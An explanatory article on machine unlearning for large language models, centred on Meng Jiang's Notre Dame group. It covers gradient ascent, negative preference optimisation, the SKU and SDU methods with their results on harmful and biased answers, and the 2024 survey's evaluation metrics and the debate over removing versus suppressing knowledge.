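# Meng Jiang on machine unlearning for large language models and generative AI

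## Meng Jiang's group and the problem of making a model forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data, knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the idea in 2015, when the models involved were mostly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Unlearning is harder in large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous collections of text. They learn many things their developers don't want them to, and nobody can locate any one fact within the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) described the field as still "in its early stages", with open problems even in how unlearning is defined. Meng Jiang, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, leads one of the groups working on it.

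Jiang worked in data mining before he turned to unlearning. He earned his bachelor's degree in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2010 and his doctorate there in 2015, according to the University of Notre Dame's profile *Meng Jiang*. The bibliography dblp, under *Meng Jiang 0001*, also lists him at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012–2013 and at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2015 to 2017, before Notre Dame. His main subject is computational behaviour modelling, which means using the traces people leave to predict what they are likely to do or want, for use in recommender systems, digital assistants and question answering.

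His recent projects reflect the turn to language models and include unlearning alongside personalised language models and several kinds of learning on graphs. According to another University of Notre Dame page, *Meng Jiang*, he is now an associate professor and co-director of the Foundation Models and Applications Lab. He has also been the Frank M. Freimann Collegiate Professor since July 2025, the university reported in *Seven engineering faculty named collegiate professors*. When the lab opened, Jiang told the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society that the hard part was getting such models to work reliably across tasks "while maintaining accuracy, usefulness, and safety" (*Notre Dame's Foundation Models and Applications Lab catalyzes interdisciplinary AI advancements*). He was speaking about foundation models in general, and his views on unlearning itself are known through joint papers.

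Zheyuan Liu is the first author of most of them. Liu began his doctorate under Jiang in August 2023, after a degree at Brandeis University, and he seems to have brought the topic with him. His own page, *Zheyuan (Frank) Liu*, lists an earlier unlearning method, ConMU, with Liu and Guangyao Dou as joint first authors and without Jiang as an author. Dou, at the University of Pennsylvania, and Zhaoxuan Tan, at Notre Dame, later co-wrote the group's main unlearning papers of 2024 and 2025. Tan's own research with Jiang has almost the opposite aim, fitting language models to individual users with one small add-on module per person. Yijun Tian, also at Notre Dame, co-wrote the first two papers. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025), a later paper, has Han Yan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, as joint first author with Liu.

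US federal agencies funded much of this work. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), the group's first unlearning paper, acknowledges five National Science Foundation grants (IIS-2119531, IIS-2137396, IIS-2142827, IIS-2234058 and CCF-1901059) and one from the Office of Naval Research (N00014-22-1-2507). Yan and colleagues list the first four NSF grants and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. They also thank the Foundation Models and Applications Lab, which Jiang co-directs, and the ND–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, where Jiang is program chair.

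### One customer's income

*Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, the group's survey of the field (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), opens with the example of a language model trained on a bank's data. Suppose one record gives the income of a customer, Ana Keller, as $84,000 (the name and figure are invented here). Given the words "Ana Keller's income is", the model completes the sentence correctly, and the bank wants this to stop. Filtering out her name would not be enough, because a vague prompt like "tell me the income of someone you know" might also produce the figure.

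A bank might want this because the law requires it. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data deleted, and California has its own privacy act. Copyright holders make similar demands about their texts. Developers also have reasons, since a model may give dangerous instructions or repeat a social bias from its training text. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts these motives into two kinds, withdrawing access to data and correcting a faulty model, and notes that they require different standards of proof. Someone who withdraws her data may be owed evidence that it is gone, while a model changed to give fewer harmful answers may only need to be "sufficiently safe".

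The ideal remedy is to delete Ana's record from the training data, train a new model on what remains, and discard the old one. The new model cannot have learned her income from the deleted record. Sijia Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this the gold standard, but hardly anyone can use it because it requires the full training set and a very large amount of computing. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise Undo Button for AI Memory*. A bank that regularly receives deletion requests would have to pay this repeatedly or save the requests for the next scheduled retraining, which Ken Liu suggests the law could simply require. The bank would also have to find every passage that reveals her income, which is easy for a row in a database but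 hard for mentions in forwarded emails.

Exact unlearning aims to produce a model that matches the retrained one, but with less computation. Since training involves chance (the order of the examples, the starting weights), this means that the two procedures must produce the same distribution of possible models. In the best-known scheme, SISA, the developer splits the training data into, say, twenty separate parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If Ana's record is in part seven, only model seven needs retraining, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The guarantee holds because the other nineteen models were never trained on her record. But large language models owe much of their ability to training one big model on all the data, and twenty smaller models trained on a twentieth each would probably be a poor substitute. SISA also has to be in place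 before training starts, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists.

That leaves approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and adjusts it until it behaves much as the retrained model would. All the methods from Jiang's group for language models work this way. A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives some idea of how close such methods can get to retraining, because its organisers used image models small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Entrants had to make a model forget certain face photographs, and the score measured how hard it was to tell their models from retrained ones. According to Ken Liu, retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and the simplest method, gradient ascent, about 0.06. The best entry therefore fell short of retraining, even though the networks were small and the target was known.

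There is usually no retrained copy of a large language model to compare with, so nobody knows how a model trained without Ana's record would answer a question about her income. It might decline to answer, or it might give a plausible guess, which could be close to $84,000. Researchers therefore test the model's behaviour instead, which requires two sets of examples.

The forget set, written $D_f$, holds what the model should no longer reproduce, which here is Ana's record. The retain set, $D_r$, holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In older work on classifiers, the retain set was the rest of the training data. For a language model that would be far too much text to process, so researchers use a sample instead. They also relax the rule that the forget set must come from the training data, and the group's survey redefines the forget set in terms of outputs. Utility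 is how well the model still performs on everything it was not asked to forget, including anything the retain set doesn't cover. For example, a bank's model loses utility if removing Ana's income also leaves it unable to explain a mortgage.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to make a trained model forget is to run its training backwards. As an example, we can use the sentence "Ana Keller's income is $84,000" and treat the figure as a single word.

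1. Feed the model the words before the figure and read off the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct next word. Say $p = 0.9$.
2. Compute the loss, $\ell = -\log p$, a measure of the model's error. At $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.1.
3. Compute the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$, which records, for each of the model's weights $\theta$, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that makes the loss larger, then repeat.

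Ordinary training subtracts the gradient in the last step, so that the error falls. Gradient ascent adds it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \lambda \nabla_{\theta_t} \ell$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. After enough rounds the model gives the true figure a tiny probability and stops producing it.

This formula has no stopping point. Ordinary training slows down by itself because the loss cannot fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. When training raises the loss instead, the loss can grow without limit. It is about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred and about 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million. At the model's output, the correction to the score of the correct word is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is close to full strength even when the fact is almost forgotten. The formula also contains no term for any other sentence, although the weights that produce Ana's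 income also help to produce grammar, arithmetic and other people's names. Each further step changes those weights arbitrarily, and researchers call the result catastrophic collapse.

Liu and colleagues saw it in their first unlearning paper, which aimed to remove harmful answers. They measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which here shows how poorly a second language model predicts the first model's answers. A perplexity of 20 means that the second model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Before unlearning, answers to ordinary questions from LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, scored just under 20. After 1,000 steps of gradient ascent they scored over 1,000, which is gibberish. Harmful answers had already fallen to 5% after 200 steps, and the other 800 only reduced them to 2%.

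Stopping early may help, but the right moment is hard to find. Sijia Liu and colleagues point out that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings. The collapse can also come quickly. When Yan and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, the model's score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to nearly zero after a certain number of steps.

A gentler variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts in the missing brake. It compares the current model's probability for the unwanted text with the original model's. Write $r$ for the ratio of the two. Working through the loss function that Liu and colleagues give in their survey, each NPO step turns out to be a gradient ascent step multiplied by

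$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin identically. As the model forgets, $r$ falls towards zero and so does the factor. In theory this can make the slide towards collapse exponentially slower. Slower is not the same as never, though: Yan and colleagues found that a strengthened version of NPO also lost nearly all its utility if they let it run.

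The other common repair is to give the model something to hold on to. Most current methods minimise a sum of two losses,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma \, \mathcal{L}_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where the first term rewards forgetting, the second penalises damage on the retain set, and $\gamma \geq 0$ sets the balance between them. With $\gamma = 0$ and the reversed training loss as the first term, this is plain gradient ascent again.

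For the second term, many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

In unlearning, $P(i)$ is usually the probability that the original model gives to word $i$ as the next word, and $Q(i)$ is the probability that the altered model gives it. If the two models agree on every word, the divergence is zero. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the original model gives "Paris" 0.9 and one other word 0.1, while the altered model gives each of them 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37, and the penalty pulls the altered model back towards "Paris". Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number.

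However, the penalty acts only on the prompts in the retain set, and it competes with a forgetting term that has no upper limit. One method that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 combined gradient ascent with randomly chosen harmless answers and a KL penalty of this sort. All three models they tried still ended with a perplexity above 1,000 on ordinary questions.

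## Removing harmful answers: the SKU method of 2024 and the work on bias that followed

Liu and colleagues designed Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU) to avoid this collapse. They wanted language models to stop answering questions like "How do I rob a bank?" while still answering ordinary ones. They trained a copy of the model to give harmful answers, measured how this changed its weights, and made the opposite change to the original.

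Removing harmful answers is a different task from deleting Ana Keller's record. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the bank's task "untraining", because it only has to undo the effect of particular records. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, given some examples of it, and SKU is unlearning in this sense. Undoing the effect of a few harmful texts would achieve little if the model had learned the same behaviour from thousands of others.

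### Subtracting the harmful training

The subtraction comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022). They fine-tuned models, training them further on a smaller dataset, then subtracted the old weights from the new ones and called the difference a task vector. Adding it to the original model gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it tends to make the original worse at the task.

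In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent also removed the toxic outputs, but raised perplexity above ten billion. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change mattered.

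SKU uses the same subtraction. If $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{bad}$ for those of the copy trained to be harmful, the final model is

$$\theta_u = \theta_o - (\theta_{bad} - \theta_o)$$

Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the original model and harmful training moves it to 1.3. The change is 0.3, so SKU sets the weight to 0.7. It does the same for every weight that the training changed. Ilharco and colleagues multiplied the vector of changes by a scaling factor, which they tuned on separate data, but SKU's formula subtracts the vector in full.

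Liu and colleagues found that simply training the copy on harmful answers did not remove enough, so they combined three losses.

- **Guided distortion** is ordinary training on harmful questions with their harmful answers.
- **Random disassociation** pairs each harmful question with harmful answers to other questions. The copy might learn to answer a question about ruining a neighbour's lawn with advice on robbing a bank.
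- **Preservation divergence** uses ordinary questions, and compares the copy's next-word predictions with the original's by KL divergence.

Each training step combines them, with $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ setting their relative strength:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{GD} - \epsilon_2 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{RD} + \epsilon_3 \nabla \mathcal{L}_{PD}$$

### Results on harmful questions

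The experiments used Meta's open models OPT-2.7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, which newer models have since replaced. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. The harmful questions and answers came from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each test used 100 questions of one kind, and OpenAI's GPT-4, given 21 labelled examples, judged whether the answers were harmful. Refusals counted as harmless, but so did blank answers and gibberish without offensive words.

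These are the results for LLaMA2-7B. "Fine-tuning" means further training on safe answers, and "gradient ascent with mismatch" is the variant with random harmless answers and a KL penalty.

| Method | Harmful answers, questions used in unlearning | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity, ordinary questions | BLEURT, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.85 |
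| Fine-tuning | 52% | 51% | 15.78 | −0.85 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | −1.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 | −2.00 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | −1.21 |

SKU was the only method in the table that removed nearly all the harmful answers and kept the model's output readable. Gradient ascent left slightly fewer harmful answers (2%, compared with 3% for SKU), but with 100 questions that is a difference of one answer. On the other two models, SKU reduced harmful answers from 54% and 55.5% to 3%.

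SKU removed harmful answers more slowly than gradient ascent, with 44% of answers still harmful after 200 training steps. But continuing to 1,000 steps did little damage, and perplexity rose only from 23.92 to 24.86. A likely reason is that the harmful copy learns by ordinary training, which slows down by itself. Liu and colleagues describe SKU's perplexity on LLaMA2-7B as better than the original model's, but their figures show this only for OPT-2.7B (25.46 against 31.51).

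Perplexity only measures how predictable the text is to the second model, here a version of GPT-2, so it can't show whether a model has kept its knowledge. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is about as fluent as the correct sentence. Fine-tuning brought perplexity below the original model's, but this doesn't mean the model had learned more about the world.

BLEURT is a slightly more direct measure. It is a trained model, built on Google's older language model BERT, that gives higher scores to texts closer in meaning. Liu and colleagues used it to compare each altered model's answers with the original's. The score fell from 0.85 for the original model to −1.21 after SKU, so the model was answering ordinary questions quite differently. Some of this may be harmless rewording, since fine-tuning on safe answers also lowered the score, to −0.85. The paper gives no accuracy score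 for TruthfulQA, although its questions have known answers. SKU kept the model fluent, but it is unclear how much the model still knew.

### What each loss contributed

Random disassociation reduced harmful answers more than any other part of SKU. Without it, LLaMA2-7B still gave harmful answers to 28.5% of the harmful questions used in unlearning, compared with 3% for the full method. OPT-2.7B and LLaMA2-13B did so for 25.5% and 34.5% when it was left out. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of harmful text that the copy learns. Perhaps matched pairs mainly teach the copy particular answers, while shuffled pairs teach it a general tendency to respond harmfully, and subtracting that tendency reduces harmful answers to more questions. If so, SKU mostly removes a behaviour, and the knowledge behind it may still be in the model.

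The plain task vector also damaged ordinary answers more than SKU did. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar problem with toxic text in LLaMA2-7B. It attributes the problem to a component that the toxic task vector shares with vectors for other tasks, so subtracting the whole vector harms other abilities. The paper compares the toxic vector with seven others, from models fine-tuned on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part unique to toxicity.

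SKU's preservation divergence loss is meant to protect those other abilities, but Liu and colleagues give a doubtful reason for it. They write that the loss drives the copy's answers to ordinary questions away from the original's, and that the subtraction then reverses this effect. A short calculation, not in their paper, suggests that the reversal would fail.

Subtraction can remove harmful answers because their probability behaves like a slope: if a small step one way raises it, a step the other way lowers it. KL divergence from the original model is more like a valley. It is zero at the original model, and a step in either direction leads uphill. For a small change in the weights $\tau$,

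$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta_o} \,\|\, P_{\theta_o + \tau}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \tau^{\top} F \tau \approx \mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta_o} \,\|\, P_{\theta_o - \tau})$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's predictions react to changes in its weights. Replacing $\tau$ with $-\tau$ makes no difference because the two minus signs cancel.

The toy weight $w$ shows the same thing if the model gives "Paris" the probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$ after "The capital of France is". The probability is 0.73 at the original weight of 1.0, 0.79 at the harmful copy's weight of 1.3, and 0.67 at the final model's weight of 0.7. The divergence from the original is 0.0084 for the copy and 0.0092 for the final model. Training that pushed the copy further from the original would push the final model about as far in the opposite direction, and ordinary answers would get worse.

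Yet the loss helped in Liu and colleagues' tests. Leaving it out of SKU raised the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's ordinary answers from 24.86 to 30.45, with smaller rises on the other two models. Adding it to a plain task vector had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 72.22 to 22.94.

The printed equations offer an explanation. They define the third loss as *negative* KL divergence, and the training step adds its gradient, which makes the loss larger. Raising a negative quantity brings it closer to zero, so this step would keep the copy close to the original on ordinary questions. Adding or subtracting the task vector would then have little effect on those questions, which fits the test results. The signs are the same in the preprint and the published version. If Liu and colleagues actually trained with ordinary KL divergence, the plus sign would match their explanation, but it would be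 harder to see why the loss helped. The calculation only holds for small changes, though, and 1,000 steps of training may have gone beyond that.

Liu and colleagues also say that they asked harmful questions only directly, without jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards), and did not test SKU on requests to delete personal data. Their results therefore don't show that SKU would work for Ana Keller. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) later tested SKU on four newer small models, where 6% to 12% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 10% to 53% before unlearning.

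### Biased answers

The group's next method for removing unwanted behaviour changed only selected weights. In *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove social bias without harming a model's ability to reason. Liu did the work during an internship at Amazon, with five co-authors from the company and Jiang as last author. By then the researchers had another reason to be wary of task vectors. They cite earlier work by Dou, Liu and others in which repeatedly subtracting these vectors badly degraded a model.

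The data came from BBQ, a set of questions about short stories designed to reveal stereotypes. In one story, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A longer version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, which makes "the man" the right answer. The forget set pairs such questions with biased answers, and the retain set pairs them with fair ones.

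The method, Selective Disentanglement Unlearning (SDU), has three stages:

1. Train a copy of the model on the biased answers. In selected layers, mark the weights whose gradients on those answers are unusually large, meaning at least $k$ standard deviations above the layer's average. Then flip a random share of the marks, so that some marked weights lose their mark and some unmarked ones gain one.
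2. Fine-tune the original model on the fair answers. In each selected layer, record the difference $\Delta z$ between its activations (the values the layer computes) on fair and biased examples. Then find the weight changes $\Delta K$ that best account for this difference, by minimising $\lVert C\, m\, \Delta K - \Delta z \rVert^2$. Here $m$ holds the marks as ones and zeros, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the marked weights, which records how they vary together.
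3. Apply the changes to the marked weights only: $\theta_u = \theta_o + m \circ \Delta K$, where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry.

The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Fairness is the share of BBQ questions answered correctly, and reasoning is the average score on six other benchmarks, including school mathematics and logic puzzles.

| Method | Fairness | Reasoning |
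|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning on fair answers | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.2% | 35.1% |
| Plain task vector | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| SKU | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| SDU | 90.9% | 50.9% |

SDU scored best on both measures, and did so again on the larger Mixtral-8x7B and on Meta's Llama3-8B. The paper's headline claim is a 62.6% improvement in reasoning, but that is relative to gradient ascent, the method that damaged reasoning most, and the averages in the table put the gain at about 45%. The more useful comparison is with fine-tuning on fair answers, a much simpler method. SDU beat it by 7.6 percentage points on fairness and 0.4 on reasoning, and the fairness gap was smaller on the other two models (4.4 and 3.1 points).

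Fine-tuning also beat SKU on both measures in all three models. In the 2024 experiments, fine-tuning had barely reduced harmful answers on the LLaMA2 models, so the best method seems to depend heavily on the task. Here it had the advantage of training on the correct answers to questions much like those in the test.

Liu and colleagues give weak evidence that SDU works as intended, by finding the weights responsible for bias. On Mistral-7B, fairness was 84.5% with neither the marking of weights nor the random flips, and 86.3% with marking alone. Choosing the weights by their gradients therefore added less than 2 points, while flipping marks at random added almost 5. The pattern was similar on Mixtral-8x7B.

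Flipping 15% of all the marks worked best on Mistral-7B. If the first stage had marked, say, 5% of the weights, this would leave more than three quarters of the final marks on weights chosen at random. Liu and colleagues explain the flips as a way to avoid overfitting to particular biased patterns, but the gain might also come from letting the correction change more weights.

The test was narrow. Liu and colleagues took the training and test questions from the same dataset, split 80 to 20, and measured fairness on 2,500 of the held-out questions. They acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of bias questions, that real data is rarely labelled as biased or fair, and that training a second copy of the model takes more computation. After SDU, Mistral-7B's remaining errors leaned slightly against the stereotypes, whereas the original model's had leaned towards them.

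At least one label in the paper's examples also looks wrong. The longer version of a story about a grandfather and grandson booking a cab says that the grandson was struggling with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable using the phone, SDU's version of Mistral-7B answered "The Grandfather", and the appendix marks this as correct. If the data contains the same mistake, the fairness score counted a stereotyped answer as correct.

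## The 2024 survey: what unlearning should achieve and where it falls short

SKU and SDU both try to remove a behaviour, and neither starts from a list of training records to delete. Liu and colleagues had set out this wider view of unlearning in their survey of July 2024. Its forget set consists of unwanted outputs $y_f$, each paired with every prompt $x$ that might produce it:

$$D_f = \{(x, y_f) \mid \forall x\}$$

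For the bank, this means no prompt should make the model give Ana Keller's income. It also makes a forget set much easier to collect, because a developer who wants to remove harmful answers can gather examples from user reports without finding the training texts that led to them.

### Accuracy, locality and generalizability

The survey divides the forget set in two. The seen part, $\tilde{D}_f$, holds unwanted outputs that occur in the training data, and the unseen part, $\hat{D}_f$, holds all the others. If $g$ is the original model, $g^*$ the unlearned one and $X$ the set of all possible prompts, the three goals are:

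$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}_f|} \sum_{y_f \in \tilde{D}_f} I\big(g^*(x) \neq y_f,\ \forall x \in X\big)$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} I\big(g^*(x) = g(x)\big)$$

$$\text{Generalizability} = \frac{1}{|\hat{D}_f|} \sum_{y_f \in \hat{D}_f} I\big(g^*(x) \neq y_f,\ \forall x \in X\big)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank wants its model to stop revealing incomes. Four, including Ana's, are in the training records. Another five are in no record, but the model can work them out from the customers' jobs and mortgages. The bank tests the model with three prompts for each income and ten ordinary questions.

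| Score | Result of the invented test | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Three of the four recorded incomes never appear, and one appears in a single reply | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Locality | Eight of the ten ordinary answers are the same as before | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Generalizability | Two of the five inferred incomes never appear | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Only one of the twelve replies about recorded incomes revealed a figure, but accuracy is only 75% because one leak is enough to fail. A model that answers every prompt with a blank page would score 100% on accuracy and generalizability, so these scores mean little without locality.

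Locality measures how closely the unlearned model agrees with the original, even where the original was wrong. If the original misquoted the bank's mortgage rate, the unlearned model should misquote it in the same way. Researchers often use general tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which measure correctness rather than agreement. A model could get different questions right after unlearning and keep the same MMLU score.

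The words "for all $x$" cause more trouble. The bank tried three prompts per income, while $X$ contains every prompt that anyone could write. If $P$ is the set of prompts tested, then for each unwanted output

$$I\big(g^*(x) \neq y_f,\ \forall x \in X\big) \le I\big(g^*(x) \neq y_f,\ \forall x \in P\big)$$

because an output that never appears for any prompt can't appear for the tested ones. Measured accuracy is therefore at least as high as true accuracy, and usually higher. If a fourth prompt, "tell me the income of someone you know", produces Ana's figure, accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Further prompts can lower the score again but never raise it. The same goes for generalizability. Locality is an ordinary average, so a random sample of questions can err in either direction.

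The formula is also too strict if read literally. Any model that can copy text will fail on the prompt "Repeat this: Ana Keller's income is $84,000", even if its developer never trained it on her record. A usable version would have to exclude prompts that contain the answer.

The formula is also too lenient, because it would count "$84,000" as forgotten if the model wrote "eighty-four thousand dollars" instead. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research in which gradient ascent and NPO stopped a model from producing the target sentence, but some of that sentence's probability moved to paraphrases.

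Finally, the formulas measure only the model's outputs. The bank could leave every weight unchanged, add a filter that blocks the four figures, and score 100% on accuracy.

### The types of method

Liu and colleagues sort existing methods into two families. Parameter optimisation, which has several sub-types, changes or adds weights. In-context unlearning changes only the model's input. The table gives their overall judgements of what each type does well, which are not based on a common test.

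| Type | How it works | Strong on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods with reversed loss | Train in reverse on the unwanted outputs | Accuracy, generalizability | Damage to unrelated abilities |
| Gradient methods with ordinary loss | Train further on kept data or on replacement answers | Locality | May forget too little |
| Knowledge distillation | Train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" steered away from the unwanted text | Locality | Costly, and may forget too little |
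| Data sharding | Train separate models on parts of the data and retrain only the affected one | Accuracy, locality | Too costly for large models in its basic form |
| Extra layers | Train small new layers to forget, with the original weights frozen | All three | May need a lot of computation |
| Task vectors | Train a copy on the unwanted outputs and subtract the change | Accuracy, generalizability | Unstable, with poor locality |
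| Operations on adapters | Do the same inside a small add-on module | Accuracy, generalizability | Unstable, with poor locality |
| In-context unlearning | Change the prompt and leave the weights alone | Accuracy, locality | The knowledge stays in the model |

Some of these operations are simple, such as negating an adapter. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, to it. The developer can train the adapter on toxic text, for example, and then replace $B$ with $-B$, so that the adapter subtracts what it previously added. Negating both matrices would not change what the adapter adds, because the two signs cancel.

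Extra layers can deal with a series of deletion requests. In a method called EUL, each request $i$ gets its own small layer with weights $\theta_i$, trained on its own forget data. EUL then merges the layers into one, choosing the weights $\theta_m$ that come closest to reproducing what each layer did on its own data:

$$\theta_m = \Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top} X_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i X_i^{\top} X_i\, \theta_i$$

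where $X_i$ holds the layer's inputs for request $i$. With a single weight this is just a weighted average. If two requests need weights of 2 and 4, and $X_i^{\top} X_i$ is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, the merged weight is $(2 + 12)/4 = 3.5$, which is exactly right for neither. Real layers have many weights, so requests about different kinds of text needn't conflict like this.

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can still use in-context unlearning. To make a film review classifier "forget" a positive review, the user writes a prompt that shows the review labelled as negative, then several other reviews with their correct labels, and then the review to classify. The false label offsets some of what the model learned from the real one.

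Extra layers are the only type of method that Liu and colleagues rate as strong on all three goals. They leave the model's original weights untouched, so the type that does best when judged by outputs alone deletes nothing. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage because nothing else in the model gets damaged, yet they criticise in-context unlearning for leaving the unwanted knowledge in the weights.

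Liu and colleagues do not appear to have revised the survey since July 2024, and later surveys divide the field differently. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* sorts methods by whether they act during training, after training or while the model is answering. It also treats how to change the weights and which weights to change as separate questions, since developers can combine the answers freely.

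### Removal and suppression

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), sort methods by whether their designers intend to remove information from the model or to suppress it, which means accepting that it may still be there and stopping the model from producing it. They classify gradient ascent and task vectors, including methods like SKU, as attempts at removal, and extra layers and in-context unlearning as suppression.

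Ren and colleagues then argue that gradient ascent also mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. They describe an experiment on TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 invented authors, that compared a model's internal representations of questions about authors it had been trained to forget, authors it was meant to remember, and authors it had never seen. If unlearning removed knowledge, the representations for forgotten authors should resemble those for unknown ones. Instead, the remembered and unknown groups stayed close together and the forgotten group moved far away. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question also made the model worse at answering the ordinary one. The model seems to have learned to recognise the forbidden subject and respond as if it lacked the knowledge. Ren and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers recovered knowledge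 that a model had supposedly lost.

They would still sometimes prefer suppression, because for many commercial purposes it may be enough that the model doesn't produce the material in normal use. In 2025 they knew of no commercial product that openly offered either kind of unlearning.

Legal requirements are a separate matter. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that related outputs are suppressed, or vice versa. Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw him recognisably because the data included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. So retraining without unlicensed images would not have prevented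 this.

The right remedy depends on the complaint. If Ana objects that the bank used her data without consent, she needs the data removed, and suppressing the output may not address her objection. In other cases suppression is enough. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on requests to remove links from Google's results but did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues note that it is still disputed how far the right to erasure applies to trained models.

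They advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort in each area of law, and not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They also point out that a company can put a filter around a model it runs itself, but can't enforce one on a model whose weights people can download.

The survey is open to this criticism because it uses one definition for privacy, copyright, harmful answers, bias and factual errors. Liu and colleagues recognized the problem of hidden knowledge, at least for in-context methods. But their formulas would give the same score to a bank that deleted Ana's income and one that only blocked it.

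### What unlearning could not yet do

Many of the open problems the survey lists come from knowledge entanglement, the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. TOFU found that models often lost unrelated information during unlearning. In image generators, removing one artist's style can change other artists' styles.

Entanglement also makes locality and generalizability conflict. To raise the model's generalizability score above 0.4, the bank must stop it from inferring incomes from jobs and mortgages. But the model uses the same knowledge to answer legitimate questions, such as what a nurse typically earns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their SKU eased this kind of conflict only for harmful answers.

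The 2024 survey treats entanglement as a balance that better methods could improve. Bogen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that often nobody can say where the boundary should be, and I think their argument is more fundamental.

School chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, so a model would have to lose a good deal of ordinary chemistry knowledge to be unable to help with any of them. The survey expresses doubt that technical solutions will improve much soon.

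Books are particularly hard to unlearn. The plot of a famous novel also appears in reviews, essays and conversations, so a developer can't easily separate the book from everything else the model has learned. Liu and colleagues report that existing methods, which train the model on random responses or replace distinctive words with generic ones, can make the model less useful and more likely to make up facts.

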